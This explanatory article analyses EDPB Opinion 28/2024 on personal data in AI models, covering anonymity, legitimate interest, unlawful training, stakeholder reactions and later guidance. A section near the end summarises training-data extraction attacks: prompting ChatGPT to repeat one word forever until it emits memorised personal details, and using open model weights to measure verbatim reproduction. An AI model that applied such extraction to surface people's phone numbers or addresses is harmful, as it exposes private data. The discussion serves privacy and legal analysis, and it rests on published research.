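# Reception and criticism of European Data Protection Board Opinion 28/2024 on AI models

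## What the opinion says and what force it has

On 17 December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, or "the Board") adopted Opinion 28/2024, a formal opinion on artificial intelligence models trained on personal data. Personal data is any information about an identified or identifiable person. The Board is the body in which Europe's national privacy regulators agree on how to apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law.

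A developer that trains a chatbot on web pages or social media posts collects many people's names, opinions and life stories, often without asking them. Under the GDPR, the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how personal data is processed, needs a legal basis for the processing. One basis is consent. Another is "legitimate interest", which lets the controller process data without consent if it passes a three-step test. The Board had to consider whether AI training can pass that test, whether a finished model still contains personal data, and what happens to a model whose training broke the law. Readers disagreed about what the Board's answers meant almost as soon as they were published.

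### Why Ireland asked

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), the lead regulator for many of the world's largest technology companies, requested the opinion. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *EDPB issues Opinion on personal data in AI models*, noted that privacy groups made multiple complaints about AI training during 2024. The complaints targeted, among others, plans by Meta and the social network X to train on their users' data.

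On 8 August 2024 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the Irish High Court to act urgently over X's training of its AI tool, Grok, on European users' public posts. X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the DPC's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). On 4 September X made this commitment permanent and the court struck out the case.

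The DPC sent its request to the Board the same day. In the announcement (Data Protection Commission, 2024), Dale Sunderland, one of its commissioners, said that an opinion should make regulation consistent across Europe and help with pending complaints about a range of companies. The authorities had no common position, as the DPC told the Board in its request. Individual regulators were still debating the subject that summer, and the lawyers Kelly and O'Shea cited a recent discussion paper on large language models and personal data as a sign of that debate.

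The Board had only about 14 weeks to adopt the opinion. The GDPR allows eight weeks from the day the Board's chair and the requesting authority agree that the file is complete, and the chair can add six weeks for a complex subject. The file was complete on 13 September and the chair took the extra time, so the deadline was about 20 December. The EDPB's *Call for expression of interest to participate in the stakeholder event* (2024) says the Board "exceptionally agreed" to hear outsiders at a remote event, which took place on 5 November. The Board chose the participants, over 150 experts from industry, campaign groups, law firms and universities according to the notice *EDPB Consultation on AI Models* (2024). It also consulted the EU's AI Office before it adopted the text on 17 December.

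### An opinion for regulators

The Board adopted the opinion under Article 64(2) of the GDPR, which allows any data protection authority, the Board's chair or the European Commission to request an opinion on a matter of general application or one with effects in more than one member state. Adoption requires only a simple majority of the Board's members. *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models* (Jambert and De Cicco, 2025), a presentation from the Board's own secretariat, notes that the request fixes an opinion's scope, whereas the Board writes guidelines on its own initiative. It adds that consulting the public is difficult before the deadline and impossible afterwards, because the opinion is already final.

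The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) is addressed to data protection authorities, which the Board calls "supervisory authorities", and not to companies. In paragraphs 14 to 16, the Board offers a framework for individual cases and leaves the investigation of particular models to each authority. It also writes that authorities should take "utmost account" of its general considerations when they use their investigative powers. Jambert and De Cicco repeat the phrase and add that the Board may follow with a binding decision under Article 65.

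The EU General Court has since found that the GDPR imposes no such duty for opinions of this kind. Its order of 29 April 2025, *Ordonnance du Tribunal (dixième chambre)* (2025), concerned a different opinion, on platforms that make users choose between accepting targeted advertising and paying a fee. Meta had asked the court to annul that opinion. The court held that the words "utmost account" in Article 64(7) cover only opinions under Article 64(1), in which the Board comments on certain types of draft decision that an authority must submit to it. An opinion on a general question under Article 64(2) has no comparable status. The DPC had told Meta that it felt obliged to take the opinion into account because authorities must cooperate. The court accepted that authorities may have to consider non-binding acts, but held that a duty to cooperate cannot make those acts binding.

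An authority that departs from the opinion can still face a binding decision from the Board. In a cross-border case, the lead authority circulates a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and the lead authority does not accept their objections, the Board settles the dispute with a binding decision. Article 65(1)(c) also allows any authority concerned, or the Commission, to refer a case to the Board when an authority "does not follow" an Article 64 opinion. The EU General Court explained that on either route the obligation comes from the later decision, and that the facts of the case might lead the Board to rethink its general guidance.

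Whether a Board document is binding affects when a company can sue. The court dismissed Meta's action because the opinion had no binding legal effect. MLex's *Meta's appeal over 'consent or pay' rejection published by top EU Court* (2025) reports that Meta appealed in July 2025. A company has to wait until an authority or a court applies the opinion to it, and can then contest that decision. A national court in the EU can also ask the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the opinion itself is valid. By contrast, the Court of Justice held in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026) that WhatsApp could challenge a binding decision of the Board directly.

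### When a model is anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. If every finished model were anonymous, a company could run one without following the GDPR's rules on the data inside it, whatever data it was trained on. The DPC therefore asked whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB answered no in paragraph 34 and said that authorities must decide case by case.

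Training a neural network adjusts its parameters, the numerical weights that determine its output, rather than storing a list of records about people. The Board explains in paragraph 31 that personal data may still remain "absorbed" in those parameters in a form that someone can later extract. Some models are never anonymous, because their makers built them to supply personal data about people in the training set. The Board's example is a generative model tuned on recordings of one person to imitate that person's voice.

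For all other models paragraph 43 contains a test with two parts, and a model must pass both:

- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant. This includes extraction that yields only a probable answer.
- The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, must be insignificant too.

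The test must be met for each person in the training data, so a low average risk is not enough. Authorities must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or anyone else. Paragraph 41 lists the relevant factors: the nature of the training data, how the developer releases the model, other information that would help to identify someone, the cost and time of getting that information, and the available technology. A model that anyone can download may need tougher testing than one that only a company's employees can access.

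Paragraphs 44 to 58 deal with proof. An authority can examine how the developer chose and filtered its sources and whether it used a technique such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can influence the result. It can also ask for audits and the results of simulated attacks, such as membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a given person's data was in the training set. Passing these tests is evidence only of resistance to the attacks tested. The list is neither compulsory nor complete. If the authority cannot confirm from the documents that the measures worked, it may find that the controller has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. How far a developer can supply such proof became a separate dispute.

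In paragraph 40 the Board also refers authorities to its most recent guidance on anonymisation. In 2024 that was an opinion from 2014, whose three criteria are whether one can single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer information about them. The Board adopted new guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026, as Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, reported in *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026).

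### Training and use without consent

The DPC asked separately how a controller can justify relying on legitimate interest when it develops a model and when it deploys one. The EDPB answered both questions together in paragraphs 59 to 108. It starts from the position that the GDPR does not rank legal bases, so consent does not take priority. A controller can rely on legitimate interest for AI, provided it has assessed and documented all three steps of the test in Article 6(1)(f).

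An interest is legitimate only if it is lawful, clearly and precisely articulated, and real rather than speculative. The Board gives three examples that may qualify: developing a conversational agent to assist users, developing a system to detect fraud, and improving the detection of threats to an information system. A developer may not yet know every use of its model, but the Board tells authorities to expect some detail on the type of model, its expected functions and the context in which the developer plans to deploy it (paragraph 64).

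Processing is necessary only if it serves the purpose and no less intrusive way of achieving that purpose is available. If a model that involves no personal data would achieve it, using personal data is unnecessary. Authorities should also ask whether the amount of data is proportionate. Technical safeguards that make people harder to identify can help the controller meet the necessity test, even if they fall short of anonymity.

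Under the balancing test, the controller cannot rely on its interest if the interests or fundamental rights of the people concerned override it. For those people, the Board considers control over their own data and risks such as identity theft, discrimination and the self-censorship that may follow from a sense of surveillance. It also considers benefits to people, such as better access to healthcare or education. Web scraping can weigh heavily against the controller if safeguards are lacking, because it indiscriminately collects large amounts of data about many people.

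Much depends on what people can reasonably expect. Paragraph 93 directs authorities to consider whether the data was public, what relationship the person had with the controller, which privacy settings the source offered, and whether the person knew the data was online. Mentioning AI training in a privacy policy does not settle what people can reasonably expect.

If a controller's interest seems to be outweighed at this stage, the controller can try to restore the balance with mitigating measures, which are safeguards beyond what the law already requires. The EDPB lists many examples, none of them compulsory in itself. A developer might replace real names and email addresses with invented ones, or leave a reasonable interval between collecting data and training on it, so that people have time to exercise their rights. If it scrapes the web, it might respect the robots.txt files that websites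 use to turn crawlers away. A company that deploys a model might add filters to stop it from reproducing personal data.

The measure that matters most for the later argument about consent is the unconditional opt-out in paragraph 102(b), which the controller offers before processing begins. Article 21 of the GDPR already lets people object when a controller relies on legitimate interest, but they must have grounds relating to their particular situation, and the controller can refuse if it shows compelling grounds of its own. With an unconditional opt-out, people don't have to give a reason. The Board presents it as one possible safeguard, so a controller may pass the balancing test without it.

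### Models trained unlawfully

The DPC's last question concerned a model whose developer had no valid legal basis for using the training data. Authorities keep their ordinary powers over that original breach. Under paragraph 114, they can impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the part of the dataset it used unlawfully. If partial erasure is impossible, they can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. Such an order must be proportionate. Authorities may weigh the gravity of the breach, the risks to people, the volume of data, the technical and financial feasibility of the measure, and whether the developer could remedy the breach by retraining.

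From paragraph 119 onwards the EDPB turns to what the breach means for later use of the model, and distinguishes three scenarios.

*The developer deploys a model that still contains personal data.* Authorities decide case by case whether the original breach also makes the deployment unlawful, and they have to consider whether development and deployment serve separate purposes. If the developer relies on legitimate interest for the deployment, the original breach counts in the assessment of that interest, partly because people may not expect further use of data that the developer had no right to process. An order to delete the data would bar the developer from using it again.

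An organisation that deploys another organisation's model that still contains personal data is responsible for the lawfulness of its own processing. Authorities should check whether this deployer appropriately assessed how the model was developed, including where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had already found an infringement. The assessment should be more thorough when the deployment poses a higher risk to the people in the training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law. An authority may take that declaration into account, but it is not conclusive.

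*The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it.* If running the model demonstrably involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the earlier breach in training should not affect that operation. The developer cannot simply claim that the model is anonymous; it must pass the full test in paragraph 43. The GDPR does apply to any new personal data that the deployer collects, such as what users type into a chatbot, but the original breach does not affect whether that processing is lawful. Authorities can still take action over the training itself.

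### What paragraph 17 leaves out

The Board confined itself largely to the questions it had received. In paragraph 17 it names five matters that it did not analyse, although they may apply to AI models:

- special category data, meaning data on health, religion, politics, sexuality and similar matters (Article 9)
- automated decision-making, including profiling (Article 22)
- the reuse of data for a purpose other than the original one (Article 6(4))
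- data protection impact assessments (Article 35)
- data protection by design (Article 25(1))

The gap on special category data is the widest, because text from the open web contains so much of it. Article 9 prohibits processing such data unless one of a limited set of exceptions applies. A controller needs that exception in addition to a legal basis, so passing the three-step test for legitimate interest is not enough. The EDPB does recall a 2023 judgment of the Court of Justice in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority. The court held that if a controller collects a mixed set of data in bulk and cannot separate the items at that point, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition, unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves. The court held that it matters here whether the person intended,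 by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public.

The Board did not say in 2024 how a developer that scrapes millions of pages could meet those conditions. It took up the question in July 2026, in draft guidelines on web scraping for generative AI. According to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, the draft does not treat incidental collection of sensitive data as automatically unlawful if the controller has concrete safeguards in place before, during and after training. The public could comment on the draft until 30 October 2026, according to White's *EDPB discusses draft anonymization, AI web scraping guidelines*.

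## Training without consent and case-by-case judgment: privacy groups against industry

The Board accepted that a company may be able to train a model on ordinary personal data without consent by relying on legitimate interest. Privacy groups doubted that this legal basis could cover a model built for no particular use. Companies and their trade associations welcomed it, but many complained that the Board had not explained how to satisfy it.

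### Whether a general-purpose model has a purpose

The privacy groups' main argument predates the opinion. In June 2024 noyb (2024), an Austrian privacy group founded by Max Schrems, complained to authorities in 11 European countries about Meta's plan to train AI on user data going back to 2007. According to noyb, Meta's new privacy policy gave the purpose only as "artificial intelligence technology". Schrems compared this to "using your data in databases", which names a technique without limiting what a company does with it. He said the result could be a chatbot, aggressive advertising or even a killer drone. noyb also objected to training a specific system such as a chatbot, but thought Meta's open-ended plan was worse.

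Privacy International, a rights group based in London, applied the point to AI models in general. Its summary page, *PI submission to EDPB on AI models*, lists the models' "fundamentally general nature" as a problem for the legitimate interest test. Meyer (2024) reported the same objection to OpenAI's GPT models in *Europe’s privacy watchdogs tell AI companies what they must do*: the company built them without a specific use in mind, and people keep finding new applications long after release.

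The argument has four steps:

1. A controller can rely on legitimate interest only if it can state precisely why it needs the data.
2. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot do so, because the model's uses are open-ended.
3. Training such a model therefore fails the test for legitimate interest.
4. No other legal basis fits, so the developer needs consent.

The Board largely accepts the first step. It explains in paragraph 78 that the more precisely a controller defines its interest, the easier it is to see the benefits and risks that the balancing test has to weigh. It distinguishes the interest, which is the "broader stake or benefit" that a controller has in the processing (paragraph 67), from the purpose. A company's interest might be to offer a chatbot, while its purpose in collecting a particular dataset might be to teach the model Dutch.

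The Board and the privacy groups disagree on the second step. In paragraph 64, the Board expects a developer to know "some context for that deployment" and how it informs the purpose of the training, but not every use of its model in advance. Relevant details include the type of model, whether the developer will use it internally or sell it, and whether the main aim is research or commerce.

By that standard, the wording that noyb attacked in 2024 would probably fail, since "artificial intelligence technology" does not identify a type of model. A company that plans a large language model to answer questions in its own messaging app is much more likely to meet the standard. The standard is harder to apply to a model that anyone can download and adapt. Its developer can describe the model and the release but not what others will do with it, and the Board does not say how much context is enough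 in that case.

The Board's example of a conversational agent does not settle the matter either. A law-firm commentary, *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment*, points out that all the Board's examples are specific applications. None deals with a foundation model, the large general model on which developers build many different products. A company that trains a model for its own chatbot can rely on the example with more confidence than one that sells thousands of other businesses access to its model.

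The example also covers only the first part of the three-step test. In its press release the EDPB added that a conversational agent can rely on legitimate interest only if the processing is "strictly necessary" and the balance of rights is respected. A footnote to the opinion recalls that in 2023 the Court of Justice did not rule out "product improvement" as a legitimate interest for Meta's use of personal data. The court doubted, though, that this interest could override users' rights, given the scale of the processing, its impact on users and their inability to reasonably expect it. A broadly stated interest can thus pass the first part of the test and still fail at the balancing stage. The privacy groups' point about generality may carry more weight there, because a developer that can say little about a model's uses cannot say much about its benefits and risks either.

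### Whether the argument leads to consent

The move to consent is the weakest step. In paragraph 59 the EDPB says authorities should consider purpose "regardless of the legal basis", so consent would not fix an undefined purpose. noyb quotes the legal standard that consent must be "specific" and "informed", and nobody can give specific consent to an unspecified technology. If the purpose argument succeeds against a developer, it rules out training for that vague purpose on any legal basis. The developer would have to define the purpose, and could then try again to rely on legitimate interest.

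An argument for requiring consent has to rest on the necessity and balancing parts of the legitimate interest test. noyb made that argument in May 2025, when it threatened legal action over Meta's training plans. It described legitimate interest as a multi-factor test and argued that every factor counted against Meta. It also argued that asking users for consent was practical, because Meta would have enough data to learn European languages if 10% or more agreed. noyb added that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had built better models than Meta without access to social media data.

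If noyb is right about the 10%, Meta would struggle to show that it needs everyone else's data. But the figure is noyb's own estimate, and noyb cites no experiment to support it. Under paragraph 73, a less intrusive alternative counts against the controller only if it would achieve the purpose "just as effectively". People who agree to training may differ from those who don't in age, language or interests. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, similarly says in *EDPB Opinion on AI Data Processing* (2024) that access to good data helps developers reduce bias and reflect the diversity of European society, but it offers no measurements either.

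Meta can also request consent much more easily than a company that scrapes the web, because it can ask everyone who logs in. A scraper usually has no relationship with the people whose data it collects, and Gibson Dunn's *Unboxing the EDPB’s Opinion on AI Models* (2024) notes that it is often practically impossible to tell them about the training other than through a public notice. Requiring their consent would in practice ban much of this scraping. Privacy International might well accept that result, since it wrote that regulators must not permit technologies merely for the sake of innovation if they cannot uphold people's rights.

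### How each privacy group received the opinion

noyb directed its first reaction at the companies. It told the news outlet Euractiv that the Board was essentially saying that all is well if a company complies with the law, according to heise online's *EU data protection directive on AI*. As far as noyb knew, none of the big AI companies did comply. That is a complaint about companies' conduct, and by implication about enforcement. It does not fault the Board for being too permissive.

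European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups to which noyb belongs, was harsher on the Board. EDRi's *The EDPB’s Rorschach Test* (2025) likens the opinion to the inkblot test because readers seem to see in it what they want. EDRi credits the Board with reaffirming the GDPR's principles, but argues that its focus on legitimate interest "opened a door" for companies to use personal data without permission and weakened the requirement for explicit consent.

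That criticism overstates what the Board changed. The GDPR has no general requirement of explicit consent for ordinary personal data, and Meta was already claiming a legitimate interest in AI training in June 2024. The Board focused on legitimate interest because the DPC had asked specifically about it. EDRi's warning that ambiguities leave room for evasion is stronger, because a company can publicly cite the Board's acceptance of legitimate interest long before any authority checks whether the company's own assessment is sound.

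EDRi also criticised the process for its speed and for "limited and asymmetrical stakeholder involvement". The dates support the complaint about speed. The EDPB (2024) announced its stakeholder event on 11 October. According to the EDPB's *Stakeholder event on ‘AI models’* (2024), the call for participants opened on 15 October and closed the same day. The statutory deadline explains some of the haste, but a small organisation that did not see the notice that day could no longer apply.

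The evidence of unequal access is weaker. The Board allowed one participant per organisation and invited trade associations as well as individual companies, so a large company could have been represented twice. EDRi gives no breakdown of who attended or spoke.

Privacy International saw little new in the opinion. Tom West, one of its legal officers, told Meyer that much of it describes what companies "should have been doing anyway". He welcomed the message that innovation is no excuse for breaking the law. His main concern was the remedy. He said it is virtually impossible to remove one person's information from a model trained on it, and he supported the Board in keeping deletion of the whole model as an option.

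### Why companies said they could not plan

Meta treated the opinion as a vindication. Meyer reports that its spokesperson welcomed the Board's "recognition that legitimate interests is an appropriate legal basis" for training generative models, but complained of months of "unnecessary delay" before regulators approved what the industry had proposed at the start of 2024. Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, called on national regulators to apply the principles quickly and pragmatically. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he was sad to have to tell his teams to launch new AI features everywhere except the EU.

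The Board accepted that legitimate interest can support AI training, without deciding that Meta's training passed the test. CCIA Europe read the opinion generously, as meaning that developers can properly train models on personal data, and called it "an important step towards more legal certainty". In the same statement, it objected that the Board had left "a lot of discretion" to national authorities and asked for a practical framework. The German digital industry association BVDW found hardly anything to welcome. It told heise online that the Board had left essential questions unanswered over 36 pages and had created more legal uncertainty, with too few technically feasible measures.

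These complaints rest on an argument about risk. An infringement can cost a company up to €20 million or 4% of its annual turnover, whichever is larger, as TechRepublic notes, and an authority may order it to delete the model. The Board lists many safeguards but does not guarantee that adopting them makes a model lawful, and authorities in different countries may judge the same safeguards differently. A company therefore cannot know in advance whether its model is lawful, and may decide to build or launch it elsewhere.

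The opinion supports the complaint about guarantees. In paragraph 48 the EDPB states that the presence or absence of the measures it lists is "not a conclusive criterion" for a model's anonymity, and in paragraph 98 it calls its list of mitigating measures "non-exhaustive and non-prescriptive". Lawyers at Gibson Dunn observe that the Board gives no concrete example of a case in which a controller can rely on legitimate interest. The chatbot example comes closest, but it meets only the first part of the test.

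Gibson Dunn also finds the standard hard to predict in two places. The first is the requirement of necessity. Large language models need so much text that their developers in practice scrape the web, and the text will often include personal data. Gibson Dunn argues that requiring each developer to prove every time that it could not have trained the model without such data would seriously impede training. The second is a footnote in which the Board mentions intellectual property violations as relevant to whether an interest is lawful. The firm doubts that breaching a data or software licence, even accidentally, should decide whether a company has respected people's privacy.

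In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues at the law firm Bird & Bird found the phrase "case by case" 16 times in the opinion and "may" or "might" 161 times. They expected authorities to diverge as a result. The count shows that the Board hedged heavily, but it is weak evidence that authorities will diverge, because "may" also appears in descriptions of risks and of authorities' powers.

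The Board's power to settle disputes also limits how far authorities can diverge. In cross-border cases, a company with its main EU establishment in Ireland deals mostly with the DPC, but companies without an EU establishment do not have this arrangement. In urgent cases, other authorities can also order provisional measures in their own countries, as noyb asked them to do in June 2024. Companies did face a risk of conflicting decisions, though it was smaller for a company like Meta than the complaints implied.

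The last step of the argument, that uncertainty leads to lost investment, has the least evidence. In *The EDPB’s AI Opinion Shows the Need for GDPR Enforcement Reform*, the legal scholar Barczentewicz asks why anyone with a choice would start an AI company in the EU if regulators might reject its compliance work a year or two later. He argues that the threat of discretionary enforcement with heavy fines can deter investment even without a ban. Andreas Carney, a partner at the law firm Pinsent Masons, likewise warned, in the firm's *EDPB opinion spurs need for GDPR AI adaptability, say experts*, of reduced investment. The mechanism is plausible, but neither offers figures. Meta announced within months that it would train on European users' data from 27 May 2025, though a start-up without Meta's lawyers and cash might have waited.

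### Could the Board have been clearer?

Gibson Dunn criticises the opinion but defends the Board on one point. The DPC's request fixed the scope of the opinion, and its questions were broad. The firm thinks the Board would have been unwise to attempt concrete answers to some of them while the technology was changing so fast. This is a weaker defence of the Board than of the opinion, because the Board could have written guidelines. Gibson Dunn itself asks when the Board should do so instead of waiting for an authority to frame the issue. The Board was already drafting guidelines on web scraping in December 2024, and later guidance narrowed some of the uncertainty.

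A better defence of case-by-case judgment is that the balancing test depends on facts, so a fixed list of safeguards would be too strict in some cases and too lax in others. Replacing names and email addresses with invented ones loses little if a language model needs only the substance of a text. But preventing a developer from linking different pieces of data about one person may be inappropriate if the developer shows a reasonable need to link them (paragraph 101). The same safeguard can be enough for adults' public posts but too little for children's data or location records.

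Still, the Board could have described a typical case and given its outcome. Jameson and colleagues considered the guidance on legitimate interest from the CNIL, France's data protection authority, more comprehensive than the Board's, which suggests that more detail was possible. They suspected that the Board had deliberately left some ambiguity to stay flexible while the technology and the law developed.

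Regulators saw more certainty in the opinion than BVDW did. The data protection commissioners of the German states of Baden-Württemberg and Rhineland-Palatinate told heise online that it was a "step towards legal certainty" for developers and users of AI, and for the people whose data they process. They acknowledged that it does not determine whether any model already on the market is lawful. Germany's deputy federal commissioner, Andreas Hartl, said the opinion enables responsible AI, but wanted legislators to set the clearest possible rules on when developers may process training data. In IAPP's *EDPB opinion sheds light on lawful AI training*, Eduardo Ustaran, a partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells, called the Board's approach pragmatic and its detailed account of how to assess particular uses of data "very revealing".

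These judgments are compatible with the industry's complaint. The opinion made it less likely that an authority would reject legitimate interest outright as a legal basis for AI training, and it listed factors for companies to document, but it did not specify how much they had to do to comply.

### Safe harbours and enforcement reform

Barczentewicz proposes to close that gap with safe harbours, in which a regulator publicly commits not to enforce against companies that meet clear conditions. The regulator can revise those conditions if circumstances change. He writes that regulators in many other fields do this without any change to the legislation. The power to revise partly addresses the worry about fast-moving technology, since a regulator could add a safeguard once researchers find a new way to extract data from models.

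A safe harbour would give companies only limited protection. The opinion does not bind national authorities, so a promise in it could not have stopped one of them from acting. Regulators also cannot prevent lawsuits, so a company that met every condition could still lose in court. People can claim damages under the GDPR themselves, and noyb bases its threat against Meta on an EU law that lets approved organisations seek injunctions and compensation on behalf of consumers. Even so, clear conditions from the regulator most likely to investigate a company would remove much of the risk of a fine.

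Barczentewicz thinks the deeper problem is institutional. In his view data protection authorities see their job as maximising privacy, while nobody makes them answer for the effects on economic growth or free speech. He considers the GDPR's text flexible enough and would change who enforces it. He floats three options:

- Politically accountable officials could take over enforcement.
- Authorities with a broader mandate, covering innovation as well as rights, could hold the power to impose penalties.
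- Privacy authorities could keep their role but would have to bring lawsuits before ordinary courts.

The first option faces a serious legal obstacle. Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to oversee compliance with data protection rules, and ordinary legislation cannot remove that requirement. Barczentewicz would reinterpret independence, but direct political control is hard to reconcile with it. The third option is closer to existing practice, since the GDPR already lets courts impose the fines in Denmark. It would bring in judges with wider experience, as he wants, but companies might wait years for a ruling and would have no more certainty in the meantime.

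Kathryn Wynn, also of Pinsent Masons, suggests changing the law to reduce the GDPR's obligations for data absorbed into a model, because training on a person's data may do that person relatively little harm. One rule she wants legislators to relax is purpose limitation, which requires a controller to collect data for a specific purpose and keep to it. She calls it burdensome and sometimes impractical. The privacy groups also think that general-purpose models fit badly with this rule, but they conclude that developers should not train such models on people's data without permission.

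## Whether the tests for anonymity and lawful origin can be applied

The Board disagreed with Hamburg's data protection authority, which had argued five months before the opinion that large language models contain no personal data. Developers therefore have to show that a model is anonymous, and companies that deploy a model that is not anonymous have to look into how it was trained. If Hamburg's view were right, nobody would need a test for anonymity, and a company that bought a model would have little reason to ask how its developer had trained it.

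### Hamburg's thesis

The authority, known as the HmbBfDI, published its argument on 15 July 2024 in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (HmbBfDI, 2024). A language model handles text as tokens, which are often fragments of words, and training leaves behind numerical relationships between them. The authority concluded that the model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*, 2024). It accepted that a chatbot can produce personal data and that the GDPR applies when it does. In its view, however, merely storing a model is not processing, and a company can lawfully use a model even if the developer broke the law in training it. Other authorities disagreed, according to the Swiss website datenrecht.ch.

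The Board answers in paragraph 37 of the opinion that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. A compressed file is roughly comparable, since nobody can read a name in its bytes but software can restore it. A language model, however, returns only some of its training data, and sometimes returns it incorrectly. The Board counts those errors too, because a false statement about an identifiable person is still personal data.

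Even if Hamburg's description of the storage is accurate, someone may still be able to extract the data. Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI, 2025) stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

The Hamburg authority reportedly abandoned its thesis at a court hearing in Cologne on 22 May 2025 about Meta's AI training. The legal scholar Paulina Jo Pesch reports this in *AI hot mess*, relying on two people who were present, one on the side of the consumer group suing Meta and the other an independent observer. Their accounts agree, but the official minutes mention only that the authority made a statement, not what it said. Pesch (2025) repeated the report that August in a submission to a consultation on language models.

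### What the anonymity test measures

The test in paragraph 43 of the opinion covers both direct extraction of personal data from the model and output of personal data in response to queries, and the two require different evidence. A person who holds the model's weights can run as many queries as they like and inspect the parameters. Filters on a chatbot's answers may reduce the risk from queries, but the Board points out in paragraph 53 that they may do nothing against direct extraction. Queries can also reveal personal data by accident, for example when a user asks about a local doctor and receives the doctor's real home address.

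The opinion is not quite consistent about how strict the test is. In paragraph 38 the Board wants evidence that personal data "cannot" be extracted with reasonable means and that no output relates to people in the training data. In paragraph 43 it accepts an insignificant likelihood of either. The less strict wording is the better guide, because it follows the case law of the Court of Justice and the Board presents it as its conclusion. Neither the Board nor the court has defined "insignificant" numerically.

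The test considers only the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The court excludes a means if it is illegal, impossible in practice, or takes disproportionate time, cost and labour. How much effort extraction takes depends on the model and the attack. In a 2023 study that the Board cites, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. The model sometimes stopped repeating the word and produced passages from its training data. With about $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, which they confirmed by matching against a large collection of web text. About 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details, such as phone numbers or email addresses.

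In a 2025 study of open models, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues used the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to calculate the probability that, given 50 tokens from a book, it would produce the next 50 word for word. That probability was above one half for 42% of the first Harry Potter novel. The percentage is a poor guide to how much personal data a model has memorised, because many copies of the novel are online and most people's details appear far less often. But anyone with a model's weights can use the same method to calculate how likely it is to produce a particular person's address. Pesch lists further extractions from GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude in 2025, but warns that most results do not generalise from one model or version to another.

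### One person's risk or everyone's?

The words "for any data subject" in paragraph 43 leave it unclear whether the likelihood of extraction must be insignificant for each person separately or for everyone in the training data combined. Suppose a developer trains a model on data about 10 million people, and each of them has an independent one-in-a-million chance of having their data extracted. Each person's risk looks insignificant, but the expected number of extractions is 10, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or about 99.995%.

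The wording suggests that the test concerns each person's own risk. Paragraph 36 of the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which the Board adopted in draft in July 2026, supports this reading. It says that a dataset is anonymous if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for every individual in it, even if some are better protected than others. On this reading, the model in the illustration could pass the test.

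Paragraph 87 supports the opposite conclusion, because the Board treats a technique as potentially successful even if it works against only one person in a large dataset. But the Board does not count a technique as successful if someone uses it to infer the salaries of a big organisation's employees, gets only one right and cannot tell which. By the same reasoning, the 10 extractions matter if the attacker can recognise them as genuine, which is often easy to do, for example by ringing an extracted phone number.

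A single verified extraction could then affect the whole model. Under paragraph 36, the GDPR applies to an entire dataset if part of it is personal and the holder does not handle that part separately. Nobody can separate one person's share of a neural network's weights as they could remove a row from a table. The developer may at first apply the test to each person's risk, but with 10 million people, they should expect somebody to disprove the result.

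Real risks are also uneven. If 1,000 people with unusual records each face a one-in-a-hundred chance of having their data extracted and everyone else faces none, the expected number of extractions is still 10 and the average risk is still one in a million, but the model fails the anonymity test on either reading.

### Anonymous for whom?

On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had passed coded comments from shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that the comments were personal data for a recipient if that recipient could realistically identify the people who wrote them. The SRB still had to tell the shareholders and creditors who would receive their data, because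 it knew their identities when it collected the comments.

The law firm Sidley, in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), calls this a "relative" approach and notes that the Board adopted it in the new guidelines. Another law firm, VISCHER, had already proposed something similar for language models in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), which takes the perspective of the people who write the prompts and can see the output.

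A hospital that trains a model on patients' letters can compare an unusual detail in the model's output with its own records and recognise the patient. An outside company that can only query the model may have no realistic way to do so. The model could therefore be anonymous for the company but personal data for the hospital.

The Board limits this approach in several ways:

- If a holder is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who may be able to identify people, the data counts as personal for the transfer, for the recipient and indirectly for the holder (paragraph 21).
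- A company that processes data on another's behalf has to adopt that other organisation's perspective (paragraph 15).
- A contract that forbids re-identification does not count as a legal prohibition, although it can support technical measures (paragraph 34).

The ruling therefore does little to help a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download. The people who download them will include some with every kind of skill and background knowledge, and a licence term forbidding extraction would not make the model anonymous. The Board also expects AI agents to make re-identification faster and cheaper (paragraph 92). The relative approach helps most when a developer keeps the weights and controls who can send queries. Even then, it differs from the opinion only in degree, because the opinion already allowed authorities to expect less testing of an internal model than of a public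 one.

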